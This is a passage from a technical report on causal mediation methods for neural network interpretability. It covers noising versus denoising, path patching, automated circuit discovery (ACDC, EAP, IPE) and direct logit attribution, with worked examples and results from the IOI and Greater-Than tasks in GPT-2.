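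Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, because it behaves along one path as if the patient had received the drug and along another as if the patient had not. In general, an active path leads from the treatment to the witness, and both an active path and a blocked path lead from the witness to the outcome. They proved that if a recanting witness exists, experiments generally cannot determine the effect, even if the researcher can intervene on every observed variable. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

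The proof compares two models that no experiment can distinguish. Illustrated with patients, there are three equally common types of patient, and the entries below show whether each type has a symptom without the treatment and with it.

| Type of patient | Population 1: without → with | Population 2: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| A | No → yes | Yes → yes |
| B | Yes → no | Yes → no |
| C | Yes → no | No → no |
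| Share with the symptom | 2/3 → 1/3 | 2/3 → 1/3 |

The treatment changes the symptom in every member of population 1 but in only a third of population 2. A trial gives the same two averages for both populations. If the outcome depends on a patient's symptom in both conditions at once, as it does with a recanting witness, these averages are not enough to predict it. With a neural network, the experimenter can run each prompt under both conditions and read off its row of the table.

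*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the criterion as a rule that each edge from the treatment to another variable can carry only one treatment value. When the component itself is the cause, a readout-only cut satisfies this rule, because the edge to the output layer carries one value and the edges to later components carry another. A cut further downstream can violate it. Suppose a head's counterfactual value may reach the output through a later head A and then a still later head B, but not directly from A. Then A has to send its changed output to B and its clean output to the output layer, which makes A a recanting witness.

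Researchers who work with human data still need assumptions to deal with recanting witnesses. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies a treatment that acts through two successive mediators, and starts from a result that assumes variables in different counterfactual worlds are independent. Recanting witnesses occur throughout transformers because, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the residual stream that a component reads also carries information past it to later layers. Researchers can still compute path-specific effects exactly in a transformer, but those effects don't necessarily add up to the total effect.

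### Separable effects

Another approach avoids cross-world comparisons by assuming that the treatment has two parts, one that affects only the mediator and one that affects the outcome without going through the mediator. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) traces this idea to Robins and Richardson. Suppose that one ingredient of Pearl's drug only caused headaches and another acted only on the disease. A manufacturer could make pills with both ingredients, either one, or neither, and a trial with four groups would estimate the average outcome of each of the four runs.

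The method works only if the split is clean. Chen and Lin note that if it is clean for every individual, the separable effects equal the natural ones. But each part may also affect some individuals along the other part's route, with these effects cancelling out on average. Chen and Lin prove that the separable indirect effect can then be nonzero even if the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. They conclude that the natural indirect effect is the more fundamental definition, although it is harder to test.

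In a neural network, the experimenter can split the effect by copying the component's output, sending one copy to the output layer and the other to everything else that reads the component, and setting each copy separately. These copies are the r and s of the four runs. If the code sends the right copy to each part of the network that reads the component, neither copy can enter the other's route, and the natural and separable definitions give the same D and S.

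### Two meanings of "direct"

Papers on neural networks use "direct" and "indirect" in two incompatible ways, depending on what they treat as the cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the patched component as a mediator. In their study of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measure the direct effects of heads on the logit difference, so the head is the cause.

| | Input is the cause | Component is the cause |
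|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt | The component's output |
| Mediator | The component | Later components that read it |
| "Direct" effect | Everything that bypasses the component | The readout path |
| "Indirect" effect | Everything that passes through the component | The state paths |

A name mover that writes "Mary" straight to the output therefore has an indirect effect in the first sense and a direct effect in the second. Both senses are valid, but a large "indirect effect" in a patching study is not evidence that the component acts through later components. D and S follow the second sense.

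"Natural indirect effect" also has two definitions. Pearl holds the treatment at its reference value while the mediator changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who holds the treatment at its new value and calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. The two are equal if there is no interaction.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value from another run, can go in two directions. Noising inserts the component's counterfactual value into the clean run, and denoising inserts its clean value into the counterfactual run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising measure different quantities, although many studies treat either result as a measure of the component's importance.

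Write V(b, m) for the output when the component has value m and its bypass has value b. The bypass is everything that carries the prompt's influence around the component, and 1 and 0 now stand for values from the clean and counterfactual runs. The four quantities are:

- pure indirect effect, from denoising: PIE = V(0,1) − V(0,0)
- natural indirect effect, from noising: NIE = V(1,1) − V(1,0)
- pure direct effect: PDE = V(1,0) − V(0,0)
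- interaction: INT = V(1,1) − V(1,0) − V(0,1) + V(0,0)

It follows that

NIE = PIE + INT

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

where TE, the total effect, is V(1,1) − V(0,0).

INT has the same form as the remainder T − D − S but the opposite sign, because PIE and PDE are gains measured from the counterfactual run, while D and S are losses measured from the clean run. With the same four outputs, the "both needed" network has a remainder of −2 and an INT of +2, and the signs are reversed for "either sufficient". Unlike the remainder, INT describes the interaction between a component's whole output and everything that bypasses it. These meet in every nonlinear layer downstream, so INT can be large even where the component's readout path and state paths are additive.

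Both NIE and PIE measure what happens when the component moves from its counterfactual to its clean value. They differ only if the effect of that move depends on the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact version of the approximation that Tan and colleagues derived for two small changes:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two runs, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the earlier squaring example, where the second derivative is 2, the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, as before. INT is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if the downstream map is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. It is also zero for a nonlinear map if the two changes have additive effects.

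Researchers test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into model weights. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable INT for any component or pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling interactions.

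### How much the direction of patching matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two directions in trained models. They ranked attention heads once by mean NIE and once by mean PIE, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | How the counterfactual prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
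| IOI | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to the similarity of the two prompts. Similar wording can't be the whole explanation, since the Greater-Than prompts differ only in two digits. Their formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the computation is in between. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from heads with effects near zero, whose ranking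 means little.

But the disagreement extends to the most important heads. The next table gives results for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs whose counterfactual uses new names. Effects are in logit difference, and ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 (L9H9) | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
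| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575, which is plausible for a head that writes the correct name to the residual stream. Removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern backup compensation, but the eight backup heads' pairwise interactions with L9H9 add up to only about 0.3. Most of the gap between the two effects must therefore come from other parts of the model or from larger combinations of heads. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers have almost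 the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

The induction head L5H5 shows the reverse. Removing it from the clean run lowers the metric by 1.082. Restoring it in the counterfactual run has almost no effect, because no name repeats in that prompt and the head's repeated-name signal has nothing to act on.

Neither ranking would recover the whole circuit. The top 26 heads by PIE omit eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The top 26 by NIE include all nine, but the four backup heads most like name movers fall from between 4th and 12th place by PIE to between 15th and 128th by NIE. The rankings agree when the prompts are more similar, but when the prompts differ only in the order of the two names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE. PIE also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its mean for 22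 of the circuit's 26 heads.

### Interactions between groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with their values from the counterfactual prompt.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The drops in logit difference from ablating the circuit and the other 118 heads separately add up to 6.19, about 2.5 more than the drop from ablating them together. With the circuit intact, the other heads help the model. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. The usual test of keeping a circuit and ablating everything else misses this change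 because it measures the outside heads' effect only while the circuit is working.

For pairs and groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops. It has the same sign as T − D − S, unlike their INT for a single component. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. The interaction in the "both needed" network is also negative, and the result fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads use the earlier heads' output.

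The interaction between two early MLP layers of GPT-2 small has the opposite sign in the Greater-Than task. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other.

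## Path patching: changing what one component sends to another

The S-inhibition heads interact with the earlier heads of the IOI circuit as they would if they acted in sequence. But an interaction between two ablations does not show that one head reads the other's output, or whether it does so through its query, keys or values. Path patching tests this directly by changing only what a chosen receiver gets from a chosen sender.

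### The sender–receiver procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for attention heads. The sender is one head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the residual stream just before the output layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the counterfactual prompt, and save all activations.
2. Start a third run, on the clean prompt, and replace the sender's output with its counterfactual value.
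3. In the same run, freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, but let the MLP layers and normalisation respond to the change.
4. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from this altered input.
5. Run the model a fourth time on the clean prompt, and insert only the recorded value at the receiver.

The path's effect is the change in logit difference from the clean run to the fourth run. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 prompt pairs. Their counterfactual prompts keep the rest of the sentence but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

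Freezing the other heads blocks every path that runs from the sender through another head to the receiver. In the fourth run, every other component that reads from the sender gets its clean output, and everything after the receiver responds normally. The result therefore covers only the link from sender to receiver and all routes from the receiver to the output. If the receiver is the final residual stream, there are no later routes, and the result is the direct effect D, apart from changes that pass through MLP layers.

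When path patching targets several receivers at once, it sets each receiver's patched input to a separately recorded value, so a later receiver does not react through that input to changes in an earlier one. For example, name movers in layer 10 depend on those in layer 9, but path patching into the queries of all of them leaves this dependence out.

Some studies measure how much changing the sender changes the receiver's output, without measuring the effect on the model's final output. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this in a transformer that classifies jets of particles from collisions. Changing one head in the first layer moved the outputs of four later heads by 1.19 to 1.45 units, and changing another moved the same four by 0.85 to 0.90. These numbers show which connections are stronger, but a large change in a receiver need not change the classification.

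### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. In each round, they used the heads from the previous round as receivers and tried every earlier head as a sender.

| Receiver | Position of the sender | Senders with large effects | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | The final "to" | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Name mover |
| Final residual stream | The final "to" | L10H7, L11H10 | Negative name mover |
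| Queries of the name movers | The final "to" | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-inhibition |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | The second "John" | L0H1, L3H0 | Duplicate-token |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | The second "John" | Two heads, including L5H5 | Induction |
| Keys of the induction heads | The token after the first "John" | L2H2, L4H11 | Previous-token |

Path patching finds the connections, but Wang and colleagues needed other evidence to name the groups. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed a name through the value and output matrices of a name mover and then the unembedding, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also chose which inputs to follow. They did not trace the name movers' values, because these heads appear simply to copy, or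 their keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with values from sentences that changed either the repeated name or its position. They summarised the resulting logit difference as

LD ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 if the heads signal the original position of the first "John" and −1 if they signal that of "Mary". T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for "Mary". Position therefore matters more than identity. Altering the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, which supports the link that path patching had found between them.

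A backward search misses any head that is inactive in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they ablated the three name movers and then repeated the first round.

The resulting circuit of 26 heads retained 87% of the logit difference when mean ablation removed all other heads. But a search for the most damaging subsets found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the undamaged model better than it predicts the effects of further ablations. It was still useful for finding a way to mislead the model. Adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more did not have this effect.

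### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one link to any set of complete paths. Their example is the two-block network from the start of the report:

G(x) = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label separates the paths:

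G*(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₁ + f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₃ + f₁(x₄))

To separate the paths, the experimenter copies the parts of the graph they share. When several components read the same output, each gets its own copy of that output and everything upstream, so that every path starts from a separate copy of the input. If all the copies equal x, the network behaves as before. To test whether certain paths are enough to produce this behavior, the experimenter gives those paths the clean input x and all others the counterfactual input x′.

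Suppose that f₁ doubles its input, f₂ squares its input, x is 1 and x′ is 0.

| Paths that receive x′ | Calculation | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + (1 + 2)² | 12 | 0 |
| Input → f₁ → output | 1 + 0 + (1 + 2)² | 10 | 2 |
| Input → f₁ → f₂ → output | 1 + 2 + (1 + 0)² | 4 | 8 |
| Both paths through f₁ | 1 + 0 + (1 + 0)² | 2 | 10 |
| Input → f₂ → output | 1 + 2 + (0 + 2)² | 7 | 5 |
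| Both paths through f₂ | 1 + 2 + (0 + 0)² | 3 | 9 |
| All four | 0 + 0 + (0 + 0)² | 0 | 12 |

For f₁, the first two cuts are the readout-only and state-only cuts, and changing both paths is a full ablation. The drops from the two separate cuts, 2 and 8, add up to 10. Changing the two paths through f₂ separately gives drops of 8 and 5, but changing both together gives a drop of only 9, because the paths interact inside the square.

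Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all unimportant paths. If three identical components each received a different input, their average could be a value that the network never produces. Reusing one input avoids this and saves computation, because each repeated term needs calculating only once.

They measure how much a hypothesis misses with the average unexplained effect:

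AUE = E[δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))]

Here G_H is the network with only the paths in hypothesis H receiving x, and δ is a measure of difference, such as the absolute difference in loss. The average total effect, ATE, is the same quantity when every path receives x′. Then

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

In the example, the hypothesis that every path matters except input → f₁ → f₂ → output has an AUE of 8 and an ATE of 12, so the proportion explained is 1 − 8/12, or 33%. This proportion can be negative because patching some paths can change the output more than patching all of them.

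### How much of induction the textbook paths explain

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to induction. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model predicts "athan" because that token followed "N" earlier. In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in an early layer records at the position of "athan" that "N" came before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

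They trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers, and tested it on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 OpenWebText documents. Two heads in the second layer, L1H5 and L1H6, behaved like induction heads. As a baseline, they treated all paths through these two heads as unimportant, which changed the loss per token by 0.702 on average.

Under the textbook hypothesis, each induction head's query and value depend only on the token at the relevant position, read directly from the embedding, and its key depends only on the previous-token head. This hypothesis explained 28.2% of the two heads' effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths to it in three rounds.

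| Hypothesis | Proportion explained | What the addition revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook paths | 28.2% | – |
| Plus paths through first-layer heads that start from the same token (for keys, the previous token) | 48.6% | The induction heads also read copies of a token that first-layer heads make |
| Plus paths from up to three recent tokens to the queries and keys | 55.2% | The heads match longer sequences, not just one preceding token |
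| Plus paths from a token to the key of L1H5 at its own position | 73.5% | L1H5 also favours certain repeated tokens regardless of what came before them |

The first addition raised the proportion explained from 64.1% to 86.2% when only the value was restricted, and from 48.7% to 72.6% when only the query was. It barely changed the proportion for the key, which prompted the search for longer sequences. Part of the evidence for these sequences was another first-layer head, L0H6, which spreads its attention over several recent tokens.

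Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the last addition after examining individual words. The patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport", even where the preceding words did not match. They proposed that L1H5 also "parrots", raising the probability of a token simply because it has appeared before and is of a kind that tends to recur. The paths from the third row explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, compared with 46% on repeats of less common tokens. Measured against the same smaller baseline, these paths explained 44% over all tokens.

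The 28.2% therefore measures how well the textbook account explains everything that the two heads contribute to predicting the next token, including parroting, and not just induction. The score is also strict because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Even so, about a quarter of the heads' effect remained unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

### What a high proportion explained leaves open

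The proportion explained shows whether the chosen paths are sufficient, but they can be sufficient without being complete. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example, several identical components decide the output by majority vote. If there are five, any three give the right output whatever the other two do, so a hypothesis that includes only three has an AUE of zero. A hypothesis that includes all five also has an AUE of zero, so the preference for fewer paths selects the incomplete one.

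Cancellation can also hide an effect. If an experimenter averages the loss before comparing it, a rise on some prompts can offset a fall on others. Wang and colleagues compared averages in this way to get their 87%. Paths can also cancel, as in the cancelling network. If two opposing paths receive the same counterfactual input, they count as unimportant together even if each has a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because they limit their claims to the test data, but the paths may not cancel on other inputs.

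The choice of counterfactual prompt also determines which paths can show an effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number's embedding in the input to head L5H6 reduced this to 82.5%, while substituting another number left it at 88.0%. This fits their guess that the head helps recognise that a number is present, which is true of both prompts in the second test.

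### Searching thousands of edges

Tracing by hand takes judgement, and testing every link takes many runs. GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges if each head has one input, and about 32,500 if queries, keys and values count separately. Researchers now often use "path patching" for a test of one such edge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the score of the edge from component i to component j as

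sᵢⱼ = M(clean run) − M(run with edge i → j patched)

where M is the measure of performance.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and considers each edge into the current component. For each one, it replaces the signal on that edge with its counterfactual value and removes the edge permanently if

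KL(after removal) − KL(before removal) < τ

KL is the divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph, and τ is a threshold chosen in advance. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still missing, so the order of testing can change the result. If either of two edges is enough on its own, removing the first has no effect and ACDC discards it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case. The replacement value also mattered. ACDC did poorly on two small transformers compiled by Tracr when it used counterfactual values, but recovered their circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

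Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, replaces separate tests with a linear estimate:

estimated change = (counterfactual output of i − clean output of i) · (gradient of M at the input of j)

One backward pass gives all the gradients. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), scoring every edge therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

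The estimate is poor where the slope changes quickly. In the example above, cutting input → f₁ → f₂ → output changes the signal into f₂ by −2. The slope of the square at its clean input of 3 is 6, so EAP predicts a change of −12, but the true change is −8. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two runs. If the network's input moves from 1 to 0, the average slope is 3 and the estimate is −6, which is closer but still wrong.

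Attribution scores can rank edges well even when they estimate patching effects poorly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP scores explained only about 27% of the variance in true patching effects on a task about Python documentation, yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC. Later work has corrected the gradients in several ways, such as adding second-order terms. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate estimates of separate effects do not make the resulting circuit faithful when the experimenter intervenes on all its parts together. Tan and colleagues likewise note that independent edge scores cannot always capture the relevance of a pathway.

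*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead selects all the edges at once. It gives each edge an adjustable weight that mixes its clean and counterfactual signals, and optimises the weights together by gradient descent. Its circuits in GPT-2 had less than half as many edges as equally faithful circuits from ACDC and EAP. The method also ran on CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of the models that automated searches usually handled at the time.

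### Pruning before patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, kept path patching but gave it fewer heads to test. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, first uses a pruning algorithm that scores heads by their weights and activations. A second version of the algorithm scores them by

|weight| × ‖clean activation − counterfactual activation‖

which favours heads that respond to the difference between the prompts. The method keeps every head that either version selects, because some heads matter to a task without changing between the two prompts. Path patching then searches this set, starting from the logits and taking heads with unusually large effects as the next receivers.

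Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the search took 60% to 93% less time. The table shows the results on the IOI task. Recall is the share of the full search's heads that the faster method also found, and precision is the share of the faster method's heads that the full search also found.

| Model | Heads, full search | Logit difference retained | Heads, after pruning | Logit difference retained | Recall | Precision |
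|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 97% | 19 | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-2 large | 193 | 93% | 92 | 68% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 76% | 36 | 76% | 56% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 61% | 137 | 62% | 74% | 54% |

The two methods performed about equally well on the Qwen models but found noticeably different sets of heads. More than one set can reproduce a behaviour, so low recall is not necessarily a failure. But on the GPT-2 models, the faster search also lost performance. It cannot recover a head that pruning has removed. Andersen and colleagues excluded MLP layers from both searches.

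### From edges to whole paths

Patching an edge affects every path that runs through it, so the edge's score can hide the effects of individual paths. Suppose f₂ passes on a signal of 2 from f₁, the output layer reads it directly, and a third block, f₃, reads it and writes −2. The path f₁ → f₂ → output contributes 2, and the path f₁ → f₂ → f₃ → output contributes −2. Patching the edge f₁ → f₂ removes both contributions, so its score is 0.

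Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), follow a change along one path and keep it out of all others. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the clean inputs of three successive components, and z₁′ the counterfactual input of the first. Then

Δ₁ = f₁(z₁′) − f₁(z₁)

Δ₂ = f₂(z₂ + Δ₁) − f₂(z₂)

Δ₃ = f₃(z₃ + Δ₂) − f₃(z₃)

Each component receives its clean input plus the change from the component before it on the path. The experimenter adds only Δ₃ to the final residual stream and calculates the new logits. If the path starts at the input, this gives the same result as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general form when only that path receives the counterfactual input. Only the components on the path have to run again.

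The number of paths is still a problem. IPE starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that extending a path never increases its contribution. The assumption can fail if strong upstream paths cancel each other, because their combined effect may fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more paths, but the computation required grows exponentially.

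On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered their method in a 2025 comparison based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The benchmark keeps a circuit, replaces everything outside it with counterfactual values, and calculates

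faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has its counterfactual value. The scores below measure the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over nine circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The multiple-choice questions ask for a colour stated in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
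|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of four edge-scoring methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Edges with a consistent sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual path | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

IPE with counterfactual values matched the best methods on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it was only moderately better than random selection. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in Qwen, which is the deeper model. The benchmark also accepts only edge scores, so they scored each edge by summing the scores of its paths. The weak result on Qwen is therefore stronger evidence against this search and the conversion to edge scores than against isolating paths.

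Edge patching measures each edge's effect exactly, but it did much worse on Qwen than its gradient approximations. Integrated gradients, averages of several methods, and selection rules have therefore replaced the 2023 methods for choosing edges. Arad and colleagues report that one team improved its circuits by resampling the data and discarding edges whose scores changed sign. These methods work well on the benchmark, but they still score edges, so they can't separate the two opposing paths in the f₃ example.

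Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, argue that earlier path patching does not isolate paths either, because it changes one component or edge at a time. This is true of the sender–receiver procedure, which leaves everything after the receiver free to respond, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general form does give each path a separate input. The difficulty that remains is what to do when paths meet in a nonlinear layer. Chen and colleagues split the MLP's response to an attention output a and the rest of its input x:

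MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + compensation

The compensation is the interaction term, which is 4 in the earlier squaring example. The split is exact, but the compensation belongs to both paths, and Chen and colleagues leave it out of the components they build paths from. In tests on GPT-2 small, removing the 325 to 622 paths they linked to a skill such as induction nearly always changed the predicted token. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect.

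*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) instead divides such shared effects among the paths. The method moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value, multiplies the derivatives along each path, and adds up the results. The contributions of all paths then sum exactly to the change in output. One example is d = a + b − c, where c = ab, with a = −1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero.

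| Path | Effect of patching it alone | Contribution by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | 2 | 1 |
| b → c → d | 2 | 1 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 |

The output is 3, so patching the paths one at a time counts the product twice, while the gradient method assigns half of the product to each input. The table also shows why Liu and colleagues score paths instead of units. By the gradient method, the total contribution of a is 0, although its two paths contribute −1 and 1. In a linear network, Liu and colleagues' scores are identical to those from path patching.

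Their search for the strongest paths uses upper bounds to skip whole groups of weaker ones. On a laptop, it searched a network of 12 layers with 128 neurons each, which has about 10²⁸ paths. Liu and colleagues have applied the method to image classifiers and to a model of the mouse retina.

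## Removing a component only from the output readout

Path patching can isolate a component's readout path by freezing everything between the component and the output layer. The final residual stream is a sum with one term per component, so the experimenter can do this in fewer steps by letting the run finish and then changing the component's term.

### Two cuts from two runs

Let c be the component's output at the last token position and c′ its replacement. Let z be the final residual stream in the clean run and z′ the final residual stream after a full ablation.

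For a readout-only cut, the experimenter runs the model normally, subtracts c from z, adds c′, and then normalises and unembeds the result. Every later component has already computed its output from c, so the change affects only the output layer. For a state-only cut, the experimenter inserts c′ during the run, and all later components run with c′ in place. The experimenter then subtracts c′ from z′ and adds c back, so the output layer receives the component's clean output and the altered outputs of later components.

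The table applies this to an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024). A head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The clean logit of 15 is assumed, c′ contributes nothing, and the final normalisation scale stays fixed.

| Run | Final stream | Head's term | All other terms | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
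| Clean | z | 0.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| Readout-only cut | z − c + c′ | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| State-only cut | z′ − c′ + c | 0.5 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Full ablation | z′ | 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

All four logits come from two forward passes and some arithmetic, plus whatever run supplies c′. The total effect T is 0.2, the direct effect D is 0.5, and the indirect effect S is −0.3. Later components have restored 0.3 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair as

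self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after a full ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution. When the scale is fixed, self-repair therefore equals the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

### Direct logit attribution

Many studies estimate the direct effect without running any ablation. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding direction of a token and divides by the normalisation scale from the clean run:

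DLA(c) = (c · w) / σ

The vector w is the token's unembedding direction, including any fixed weights in the normalisation layer, and σ is the scale. To attribute a logit difference, the experimenter subtracts the incorrect token's direction from the correct token's. One forward pass gives the attribution of every component.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derived the link to a readout-only cut. If σ is fixed, then

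D = DLA(c) − DLA(c′)

If the replacement is zero, the second term disappears and attribution equals the direct effect. The two can differ greatly when the replacement is a mean. For example, a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris" on every prompt has an attribution of 0.5, but replacing its output with the mean leaves that logit unchanged, so its direct effect is zero.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used this decomposition to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned model was worse at choosing definitions of medical terms (74.1% against 76.1%) and at recognising whether a word was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). On the second task, 367 of the 368 items that only the fine-tuned model got wrong were words it mistakenly labelled as jargon. Keng and Sun closed the gap between the models by giving each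 component's direct contribution an adjustable weight and training only these weights. Setting a weight to zero is a readout-only cut with zero as the replacement, and other weights are partial versions of this cut.

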